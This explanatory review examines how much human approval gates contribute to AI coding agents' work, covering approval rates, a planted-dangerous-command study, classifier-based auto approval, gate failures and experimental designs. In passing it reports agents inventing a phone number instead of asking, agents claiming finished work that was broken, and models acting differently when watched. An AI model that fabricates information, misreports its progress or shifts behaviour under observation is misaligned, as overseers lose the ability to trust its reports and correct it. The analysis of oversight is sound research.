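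The method is cheap and safe because nobody has to run the agent to score it. It can also show how developers use the settings they are given. Cihon and colleagues found that most of the applications kept AutoGen's defaults, so whoever chooses the defaults strongly influences how much human oversight there is in practice.

But the code can't show whether the approver reads anything. An agent set to "always" gets the same score whether the developer studies every command or approves them all unread. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that judging the human's part would require knowing the needs and competence of the intended users, which is outside the scope of their method. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* criticizes code inspection more broadly, for missing the interaction between user and agent altogether.

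It can be hard to tell whether a gate exists at all. An AutoGen agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply, so the human can veto an action but doesn't have to approve it. An application might also have one agent that talks to the user and several others that work without consulting anybody. The number of stops is also a poor guide to how much they matter. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several ways of finding information is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest the answer might depend on which kinds of action need approval, which their three-level score doesn't record.

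Code inspection is therefore decent evidence for the deployment claim, at least about defaults. It is weak evidence for the run claim because it doesn't show what people contributed. It provides almost no evidence for the capability claim, because an application set to "never" would get the same human-in-the-loop score even if its model failed every task.

### What a gated success can show

A critic can accept the configuration argument and still object to how people use it. The billing agent succeeded with a developer at every gate. If the developer helped it at any of those gates, its success is not evidence that it could have succeeded alone. For example, if the developer mentioned the tax module at the nineteenth prompt, the success shows what the agent and the developer can do together.

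The same worry applies when the developer rejects a command. Suppose the agent fixes the bug in 80 of 100 runs with the gates on, and the developer rejected a command in 15 of those 80. Some of those rejections may have prevented a failure, and others may have made no difference. It would be a mistake to quote 80% as the agent's own success rate, because without the developer it might have succeeded in anywhere from 65 to all 80 of those runs.

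The best reply is to concede this objection. Under the configuration argument, a gate doesn't refute the capability claim, but a success behind a gate may still not support it. If the gate is just a setting, though, a tester can switch it off and run the task again, in a sandbox if necessary. A company that insists its gates make no difference should be willing to run this test.

### A gate that stays on

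Another objection is that "only a setting" makes an important control sound trivial. If a company requires sign-off before every billing release, and the rule holds, no release goes out without a person's approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng and colleagues' levels for regulated industries, treats the levels as safety controls because they determine where the checkpoints are and who is accountable for decisions. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same levels to sort agents by risk and requires stricter governance for higher autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues worry in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that people give up more control as agents become more autonomous. For anyone who shares that worry, whether the gate is on is one of the most important facts about the system.

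Official definitions give this objection some support. The EU's AI Act, which Cihon and colleagues quote, describes autonomy partly as acting with some independence from people and partly as being able to work without them. The billing agent's gates plainly reduce its independence but needn't affect its ability to work without people. A 2005 guide from the US standards institute, NIST, reserves the term "fully autonomous" for systems that should be able to carry out their whole mission, within set limits, without human intervention. Nobody expects the billing agent to do that while its release gate is on.

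The reply is that these are good reasons to care about the deployment claim, and the configuration argument doesn't dispute them. A gate that holds means the deployed system doesn't work without human involvement, but it doesn't make the agent less able to find bugs.

How reassuring a gate should be depends on who can remove it. The person who builds a Breeze agent can let it act without approval. In Apple's case, neither the agent nor its user could change the block on simulated clicks, so that gate was part of the environment and the first premise of the configuration argument was false. If any developer at the billing company can turn off the release sign-off, the company is relying on its developers not to do so. It then needs to know what the agent could do with the gate off as well as what it does with the gate on.

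The answer also depends on what the gate protects. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* points out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. One gate before an irreversible step may therefore matter more than forty gates before test runs.

### When the model asks by itself

The configuration argument is weakest when the model asks for confirmation without a gate forcing it to. Claude, for example, has a trained tendency to ask about ambiguous tasks. This tendency is part of the model and no scaffold setting removes it, so the first premise is false. The second premise doesn't help either, because removing the tendency permanently would require changing the model.

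Cihon and colleagues score applications by inspecting their code and leave out the model's behaviour, so they could rate an application as never consulting the user even if its model keeps trying to. Feng and colleagues' definition handles this case better because they count constraints in the model, as well as in the interface, among the ways developers design autonomy.

A defender of the capability claim can reply that an agent that tends to ask may still be able to continue without an answer. People who always check with their manager can often manage well when the manager is on holiday. A tester can check this by telling the agent that nobody will be available and that it should use its own judgement. If the billing agent then finishes properly, it was asking its earlier questions out of habit.

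Telling an agent to use its own judgement works for some questions and not others. If it asks "Shall I run the tests?", telling it to go ahead does no harm. If it asks whether customers' contracts require rounding each item or only the total, and the answer isn't in any file it can read, telling it to use its judgement makes it guess. The agent in CRUX #1 knew that the team would judge it on avoidable requests, and it invented a phone number when it should have asked for one. An agent told not to ask may finish more tasks but do some of them worse.

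Morris and colleagues instead treat knowing when to ask for help as an ability. They want tests of AGI to include it, and they say that even an AI at their highest level of autonomy "knows when to consult humans". On this view, the question about rounding counts in the agent's favour. At Feng and colleagues' highest level, the user has no way to answer. An agent that works alone for a month and asks one sensible question could be fully autonomous on Morris and colleagues' scale but not on Feng and colleagues'.

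Both replies have some merit, but each applies to a different kind of question from the agent. An unnecessary request for confirmation counts against the capability claim only if the agent can't do the job properly after being told that nobody will answer. If the agent asks for information it has no way of getting, the task as set needs a person, and a more capable model would have to ask too. A tester who tells the agent not to ask should report that instruction with the result, because the agent that customers use may not have it and may still stop to wait for a reply.

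## How carefully do people review what agents ask them to approve?

When people answer a coding agent's permission prompts, they nearly always approve. Anthropic's August 2026 post reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude presents for approval.

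The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run anything through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing every command.

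Even so, a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex. Testing this requires showing users bad commands and seeing whether they approve them.

### Why prompts and plans need separate figures

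Permission prompts are so numerous that they largely determine any combined approval rate. If users responded to the billing agent's forty prompts and one plan at typical rates, the pooled approval rate would be about 96%, even though users reject two in five plans.

Refusing a prompt stops one command, but rejecting a plan usually sends the agent back to revise it, which can change how it does the whole job. A few minutes of reading a plan may also prevent an afternoon of work in the wrong direction, while reading `npm test` for the twentieth time prevents very little.

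Developers seem to want their attention used this way. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how often a coding agent consults its user. In its initial survey, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the rejection figures.

A 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people don't say yes to everything, so anyone who cites the 97% to argue that human approvals are empty can make that argument only about permission prompts. The rejection rate doesn't show that the reviewers were right, or even that they read the plans closely, since some may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

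### The swapped prompt

To test how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the experiment was about approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

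Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had let through.

People also refused the dangerous command less often later in a session: about 17% did when it came early, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The cause is probably fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Random timing of the swap would address this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random.

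The setting matters too, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had no data of their own to lose. A person who assumes that a test environment is disposable has little reason to study each command, and might be much more careful with a live billing system. But people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. It isn't obvious which effect is bigger.

Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval in its own product, so it needs independent replication. The 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how often safe commands were blocked too, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) documents such overblocking in tests of automated approvers for coding agents. Approvers that read only the text of a command tended to block both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. For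 instance, the command `make clean && make` looks the same in a project where it deletes temporary files and in one where it deletes something valuable.

Some evidence comes from real work rather than an artificial setting. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

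### Do people always miss so much?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much better reviewing, though in rather different conditions. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unnecessary ones and 94% of the necessary ones.

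Participants' answers depended on what was at stake. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have approved the phone call because they read the request and liked the idea, not because they weren't paying attention.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether the wording of the prompt was part of the problem. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but a reviewer who sees only this final request can't know that the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows.

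In one study, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 approval requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats. People who saw a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when requests showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when they also included the user's original instruction and a full log. Presenting the same facts as a statement of the action's consequence lowered it to 24.2%, but with only 20 people per format, this last improvement could be due to chance.

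People reviewed requests better with the consequence statement, but their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 with the short description. They also approved fewer safe requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests each person saw | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One, among ordinary coding prompts | 14% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 60% |
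| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because a deliberately dangerous shell command differs from an unwanted lounge pass. The pattern still makes sense, because participants in the two smaller experiments had nothing to do but review, in short sessions where bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and saw a single bad command. The billing developer is in much the same position as those testers, but works on their own company's code.

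### Fatigue, trust and uninformative prompts

Psychologists and safety researchers have seen this kind of failure in other settings as alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings after too many false ones. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* traces the idea to aviation and nuclear power, where false alarms were common. Hospitals had the same problem when they installed software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies.

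*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides are justified. At one medical centre described in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce far fewer alerts.

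A high rate of overridden drug alerts in a hospital is easier to defend than a high rate of commands approved without being read. A doctor who overrides an alert has usually chosen the drug and knows something about the patient, so the doctor may be acting on knowledge the software lacks. A developer at a permission prompt didn't choose the command and may never have seen one like it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. It also cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Developers delegate work partly so that they can do something else, and this research predicts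 that they will watch less carefully while they do.

Cutting forty prompts to three should help with fatigue, but a developer who trusts the agent might still approve all three unread. Trust probably isn't the whole explanation, because people who deferred to the agent on everything wouldn't reject 39% of its plans. Repetition and uninformative prompts seem more likely to explain the difference.

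*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in the script. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often a careful refusal prevented damage.

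In a survey of 115 software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues found that 48% believed they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers had also done this, more of them should have noticed a clearly dangerous command.

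People who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its approval requests closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code did so at a rate of 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% for everyone else. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

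People who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what has changed, were, however, less likely to wave through several of the riskier kinds of action. They may be more careful in general, or a diff may give them something definite to check.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced Claude Code users gave the agent full automatic approval more often but also interrupted it more often, which complicates the idea that people gradually stop paying attention. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

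Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. If they only became careless, interruptions should fall as automatic approval rises. A beginner checks each action before it happens and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. The billing developer might switch off all forty prompts, watch the changes appear and stop the agent when it starts editing the wrong module. That developer may contribute more without approving anything than one who presses Enter forty times.

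*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers oversee agents from configuration and planning through later checks. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, although 40% also reported letting an agent run with little active monitoring.

Experienced users' higher interruption rate may not mean that they supervise more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, from the same figures, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at 9%, more than nine turns in ten pass without an interruption. Some interruptions also have nothing to do with supervision, and in 17% of those that Anthropic sampled, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more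 human input however closely they watched. And people who reach 750 sessions are a self-selected group who liked the product enough to keep using it.

Wu and colleagues asked whether people who gave agents more autonomy compensated by reviewing actions more closely or using more safeguards, and found no sign that they did. More autonomy generally went with more approval without close review, and it had no significant link to the use of safeguards such as restricted access. The shift in supervision is therefore plausible for some users, but it would be rash to assume that everyone who has turned off the prompts is monitoring the agent.

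Anthropic also warns that software may be a special case because people can test and compare code before releasing it. Waiting to step in until something looks wrong could work badly in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Missing a danger is different from adding nothing

People who miss 86% of dangerous commands may still contribute to the agent's work, because that figure measures safety rather than who did the work. Suppose the billing developer approves a command that would wipe the customer database. The developer has failed as a safeguard, but may have given the agent the tax-module hint an hour earlier, without which it might never have found the bug. Someone else might refuse every dangerous command but know nothing about billing.

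Anthropic's experiment recorded whether testers approved one planted command. It didn't measure whether their other refusals or comments improved the code, so we can't use the 13.6% to work out how many of the testers' agents would have finished without them. Ordinary work also doesn't resemble the test very closely. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, the service that other developers build on, appeared irreversible. A reviewer may therefore go days without seeing a command like the planted one, and the agent's success over those days will depend on other things.

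People seem to help mostly by correcting the direction of the work. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, and 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. In the same survey, 41% said they often found agents claiming to have finished when parts were missing or broken, so some of the most useful human input may come after the last approval gate.

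Refusing a dangerous command can both protect the company's files and help the agent finish its task, for example when the command would have deleted the agent's half-finished fix. Given the experiment's results, it seems less likely that a typical yes at a permission prompt reflects careful thought. The experiment provides no comparable evidence about the care people put into plans, hints or corrections.

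### A classifier takes over the prompts

Programs increasingly answer agents' permission prompts in place of people. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one such program, a classifier, as a research preview on 24 March. From 14 August, auto mode was the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, though users could choose another mode. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

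In auto mode, the classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

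OpenAI made a similar option available in Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that replaces the user in approving actions that cross the sandbox boundary. It approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, compared with the 97% that human users approve in Claude Code, though the requests are of different kinds. The high rate alone doesn't show that the reviewing agent has stopped reading the requests.

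The change of default matters a lot for the deployment claim, because a developer who starts the billing task in auto mode may see none of the forty permission prompts, even if the plan and the release still need a person's approval. The classifier's approvals aren't human involvement, though whether they should count as outside help is a separate question. The 97% figure describes people answering a steady stream of mostly harmless requests. Someone who sees a prompt only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row has a much better reason to read it, but may have been away from the work for an hour and know less about what the agent is trying to do.

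## How can a test tell whether approvals helped the agent?

If the billing developer gave forty-two bare approvals, a program that always says yes could have replaced the developer without changing the result. This is the best argument for ignoring approvals. It works for a single run, but finding out how often the agent would succeed alone requires an experiment.

### The rubber-stamp argument

The argument has four steps:

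1. At every gate in the run, the person gave a bare approval.
2. A bare approval has the same effect on the agent's work as a yes from a program that approves everything.
3. So, given the same random draws, timing and environment, the program would have produced the same run.
4. So the person added nothing to the result that the program couldn't have added.

The third step follows because the agent proposes the same command at each gate, whether a developer or a program approves it. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so this comparison has to hold the random draws fixed. Nothing differs before the first gate, so the agent proposes the same command in both cases. Once the developer or the program approves it, the scaffold runs the command and the model receives the same output. The agent then proposes the same command at the second gate, and so on to the forty-second.

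The other conditions are easy to break. If the developer takes ten minutes to approve the release and a login expires in the meantime, the run would have gone differently with an instant approval. If the developer restarts a broken test server while the agent is waiting, the log still shows only an approval, but the program would have left the server broken. The agent must also have the same instructions in both cases, because it may work differently if it expects someone to check.

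When the conditions hold, the run claim is true in the sense that no human changed the result more than automatic approval would have. Permission itself might still count as a contribution, because a program can reproduce the effect of an approval without having the authority to give it.

The name is a little unfair, because the argument applies just as well to a developer who read every command and was ready to refuse.

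The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar standby case in 1969. In a typical version, Black wants Jones to do something and will force him if he seems about to decide against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is morally responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. The case concerns moral responsibility, not who completed a task, so it doesn't settle the question about the billing agent. But it makes it easier to accept that someone can be ready to step in and still play no part in what happens. Unlike Jones, who didn't need Black's permission, the agent would have stopped without approval.

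### From one run to a success rate

Now suppose that the company runs the task many times. The following numbers are only an illustration. The task has forty gated steps, and at each one the agent has a 2% chance of proposing a mistake that would end the task. The approver catches a mistake with probability h, and the agent then repairs it. A step fails only when the agent makes a mistake and the approver misses it, which has probability 0.02(1 − h). The chance of getting through all forty steps is therefore:

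(1 − 0.02(1 − h))^40

| Approver | h | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A program that always says yes | 0 | About 45% |
| Someone who catches mistakes as often as Anthropic's testers refused the planted command | 0.136 | About 50% |
| An attentive expert | 0.8 | About 85% |

A typical reviewer would barely improve the agent's chances, while a very good one would nearly double them. But the 13.6% figure comes from dangerous shell commands, and people may be better or worse at spotting a mistake that ruins a billing fix.

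In 1,000 runs with the expert approving, the agent would make no mistakes in about 446. In the other 554, the expert would catch the first mistake 443 times and miss it 111 times, and each miss would end the task. A tester who wanted to count only "autonomous" runs might drop the 443 because they contain a refusal. That would leave 446 successes in 557 runs, a success rate of 80%, for an agent that succeeds only 45% of the time by itself.

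The rubber-stamp argument applies to all 446 of those successes, so the run claim is true for each. The 80% figure is still misleading because the expert's refusals removed most of the runs in which the agent would have failed. Keeping all 1,000 runs and counting any run with a refusal as a failure gives the correct rate here, 45%. In practice, this method would underestimate the agent's success rate, because some refusals are mistaken and the agent would have succeeded without them.

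Dropping cases from an experiment can change its success rate substantially. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested how people affect an agent's work by letting some of them edit its plans. To study a later stage separately, it excluded the cases in which editing had made the plan worse. On one task, this raised the success rate from 75% to 94% among people who edited the plan but left its execution to the agent. The exclusion was reasonable for studying the later stage, but quoting the 94% as the result of letting people edit plans would be misleading, because it leaves out the plans they made worse.

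### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

If refusals are independent, Claude Code's 97% approval rate implies about a 70% chance (1 − 0.97^40) of at least one refusal in a run with forty prompts. The argument that approvals do nothing because users almost always grant them would then apply to only about three in ten such runs.

Refusals probably aren't independent, since some people refuse more often than others and some tasks produce more bad commands. All the refusals could come from a tenth of the sessions, for example, and an overall approval rate wouldn't show it. A tester therefore needs to count the refusals in each session.

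Another way to argue that approvals do little is to measure how much information they can carry. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If p is the chance of a refusal, the average information in an answer is at most:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no answer to a permission prompt carries at most 0.19 bits on average at a 3% refusal rate, and an answer to a plan carries at most 0.96 bits at a 39% rate. All forty permission prompts together carry at most about 7.8 bits. This limit doesn't apply to a comment such as "the rounding happens in the tax module", which can carry far more information.

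However, bits measure how unpredictable an answer is, not how useful it is. An approver who tosses a coin at every prompt provides a full bit each time without knowing anything about the task. An approver who says yes thirty-nine times and then stops the agent from deleting its own half-finished fix provides far fewer bits but may save an afternoon's work. The small number of bits does show that bare answers can't teach the agent much about billing, but those answers can still prevent a failure.

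### A three-way comparison

A tester can measure how much approvals help by giving the agent the same tasks under three arrangements. In the first, a person answers the approval prompts. In the second, a program approves every request. In the third, the prompts are turned off and the agent knows it. Each run should start from an identical copy of the environment. The person should be able to answer only yes or no, so that the experiment doesn't also measure the effect of hints and corrections.

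| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Live approver against automatic yes | The effect of the person's refusals, both good and mistaken, and of the time they take |
| Automatic yes against no prompts | The effect of the prompts themselves, including any change in the agent's behaviour when it expects review |
| Live approver against no prompts | The total effect of having a human at the gates |

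A company deciding whether to keep its approval gates mostly needs to know their total effect. Someone judging the capability claim needs to know how often the agent succeeds when every request is approved automatically or when there are no approval prompts, since no human contributes in either case.

Inspect's automatic approver can approve the agent's requests without a person, and *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) has a similar program that confirms every request for permission from a web agent. An automatic yes can answer "Do you give permission to proceed?" but not "Which of these two accounts should I use?", so the tester has to give the agent that kind of information at the start. The program should also wait about as long as a person would, in case delays affect the task.

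The agent should receive the same instructions whether its requests go to a live approver or get an automatic yes. Telling it that a developer will review its commands would be false when approval is automatic. A simple solution is to tell it in both cases that every command needs approval and that the approver may be a person or a program.

### Does the agent behave differently when it expects review?

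An agent that expects review might explain itself more carefully or choose safer commands. It might also be more reckless if it has learned that someone else will catch its mistakes. The evidence on how strongly models react to such expectations is mixed. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) argues that models systematically change their behaviour when told that someone is observing them. But in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate at which they admitted to using a hint by only 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

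*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested a change to the sentence about approval in agents' instructions. Over 1,920 matched pairs of runs, requests for approval of actions the agent was already allowed to take fell from 278 to 112. Requests about actions that did need approval hardly changed, going from 1,030 to 1,015. The agents completed 1,588 tasks under the old wording and 1,620 under the new, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing one sentence can therefore more than halve an agent's unnecessary requests with little effect on how often it succeeds. A tester who counted requests without keeping the wording fixed could easily mistake the drop for a change in ability.

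### Does the gate work?

Before comparing anything, the tester should check that approval lets an action happen and refusal stops it. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* that neither is guaranteed. In one experiment, agents left seven of 300 approved actions unfinished, sometimes because they asked again about something the user had already approved. In another, the agent toolkit CrewAI recorded every approval but failed to restart the approved step after certain pauses, so 336 of 672 approved actions never happened.

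A refusal can also fail to take effect. Deng and colleagues tested 59 publicly shared workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office work, and four carried out the action after the person clicked "Reject". One followed the correct path for a rejection but then recorded the status as "Approved".

These faults would distort the comparison. A lost approval would make the agent do worse with an automatic yes than with no prompts, even if the prompts didn't change its behaviour. An ignored refusal would make a good approver look useless. Testing the gate also doesn't test the approver's judgement. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) compared a robot-control system with and without an approval gate and found that the gate blocked every unapproved high-risk request. But the researchers generated the approvals at random, and they warn that the result is not evidence of the quality of human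 judgement.

### Mistaken refusals and lucky ones

The success formula leaves out mistaken refusals, so it can only make an approver look helpful. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the shortest prompts refused 8.3% of safe requests. At that rate, the billing agent would face about three mistaken refusals in a forty-prompt run. Suppose the expert who catches 80% of real mistakes also refuses safe commands at that rate. If the agent failed to find another way forward after one in five of those refusals, its success rate would fall from 85% to about 44%, slightly lower than with a program that approves every request.

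Some refusals help by luck, because any refusal may make the agent try again. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested this with an automatic gate, a program that reads an agent's internal state, estimates whether its last step worked, and blocks the agent from moving on if the step seems to have failed. The researchers made some actions fail without warning, then compared this gate with no gate and with one that blocked at random about as often.

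| Success rate | No gate | Random blocking | Informed blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | 42.5% | 58.2% | 61.2% |
| Simulated online shopping | 8.5% | 4.5% | 13.5% |

In the household tasks, random blocking produced most of the improvement. About 80% of the steps the gate checked followed a real failure, so telling the agent to try again was nearly always right. In the shop, random blocking halved the success rate, and even after an informed block the agent often kept browsing the site without choosing the missing option. The gate was a program and the failures were artificial, so these numbers don't apply to human approvers. But they show that a live approver can outperform automatic approval without using any judgement. To show that the person's judgement helped, a tester should add a fourth arrangement in which a program refuses at random as often as the person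 does.

### How many runs would it take?

A small experiment will miss the effect of approvals if typical approvers raise the billing agent's success rate only from 45% to 50%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need roughly 1,400 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the live approver would have to answer about 56,000 prompts. Detecting a difference between 45% and 85% would take only about 20 runs of each kind.

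Agents' results also vary a lot by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting an improvement of two points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. If a company runs its test once with approvals and once without, a three-point gap is very weak evidence that the approvals made a difference.

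The rubber-stamp argument can reduce the number of runs the tester has to repeat. If a live run contains no refusals, we already know what automatic approval would have done. For each of the other runs, the tester can restore a copy of the environment saved just before the first refusal, answer yes instead, and let the program approve everything from there. In the illustration with the expert approver, the tester would repeat only 443 of the 1,000 runs. All 443 would fail, which gives the agent's true success rate of 45%. The repeated runs have to happen in a sandbox because they include commands that a reviewer refused.

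### What published experiments have found

*Plan-Then-Execute* comes closest to comparing a human approver with automatic approval. The researchers had 248 people complete six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and fairly weak model. Some people could edit the agent's plan, some could check each action before it ran, some could do both, and the rest had to accept whatever the agent did. The table shows how often the result was correct overall and on three of the tasks.

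| Task | Fully automatic | Person checks actions | Person edits plan | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Making two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

On average, human involvement made no clear difference, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who checked its actions could correct this. The alarm plan was already correct, so people's edits couldn't improve it and could make it worse. The currency plan put two trades in one step, and the agent carried out only one of them unless someone split the step.

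Of the 124 people who could check the agent's actions, 114 changed at least one by giving feedback or choosing a different action themselves. The experiment therefore measures the effect of active help from people with no special expertise, rather than approval alone. If that help didn't clearly improve the overall result, approval alone probably wouldn't have done better with the same agent and tasks.

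*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) avoided one of the problems above by keeping the agent's behaviour fixed. Its 22 participants watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator using websites designed to mislead people, for example with boxes already ticked. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. People avoided the pre-ticked boxes in 80% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 33% when using the site themselves. This compares people with and without an agent, so it doesn't show how much the people added to the agent's work. A recording also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

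Larger experiments use language models to play the human. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 397 tasks in areas such as customer service, coding and research. The models' average success rate was 8.4 percentage points higher with a simulated person as an equal partner than when they worked alone with every action approved by default. GPT-4.1 gained the most, 16.9 points, while the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained nothing. The partner could answer questions, comment on drafts and take over actions, so the gains mostly measure the effect of that help.

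In a further experiment with GPT-4.1, Wu, Huang and colleagues allowed only one kind of human input at a time. When the simulated person could only control actions, by approving, refusing, changing or taking over, no protected action went ahead without permission. That was true in only 51% of the relevant tasks with clarification alone and 54% with feedback alone. Control was less effective at rescuing tasks that the agent had failed alone. When the agent lacked information that the person had, control rescued 33% of its failures and clarification rescued 48%. When the work needed repeated checking, control rescued 17% and feedback rescued 31%. A plain yes or no probably has an even smaller effect, because control also included changing actions and taking over.

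Rescue rates also overstate how much the human helped, because they leave out tasks that the agent completes alone but fails with a human involved. With a partner, GPT-4.1 rescued 7.7% of the airline tasks it had failed alone, yet its success rate across all the airline tasks fell from 16.1% to 9.7%. *HAS-Bench* counts both rescued and spoiled tasks when it compares an equal partner with a more active one, who rescued 27 tasks and spoiled 13. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) likewise counts fixes and new faults separately when one model reviews another's code.

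Agents improve more in experiments with still more helpful simulated users. *Magentic-UI* correctly answered 30.3% of 162 general research questions alone, and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about the tasks. It asked for help on only 10% of the questions. A few well-placed hints can evidently improve results a lot, which is a reason not to judge human help by how often it occurs.

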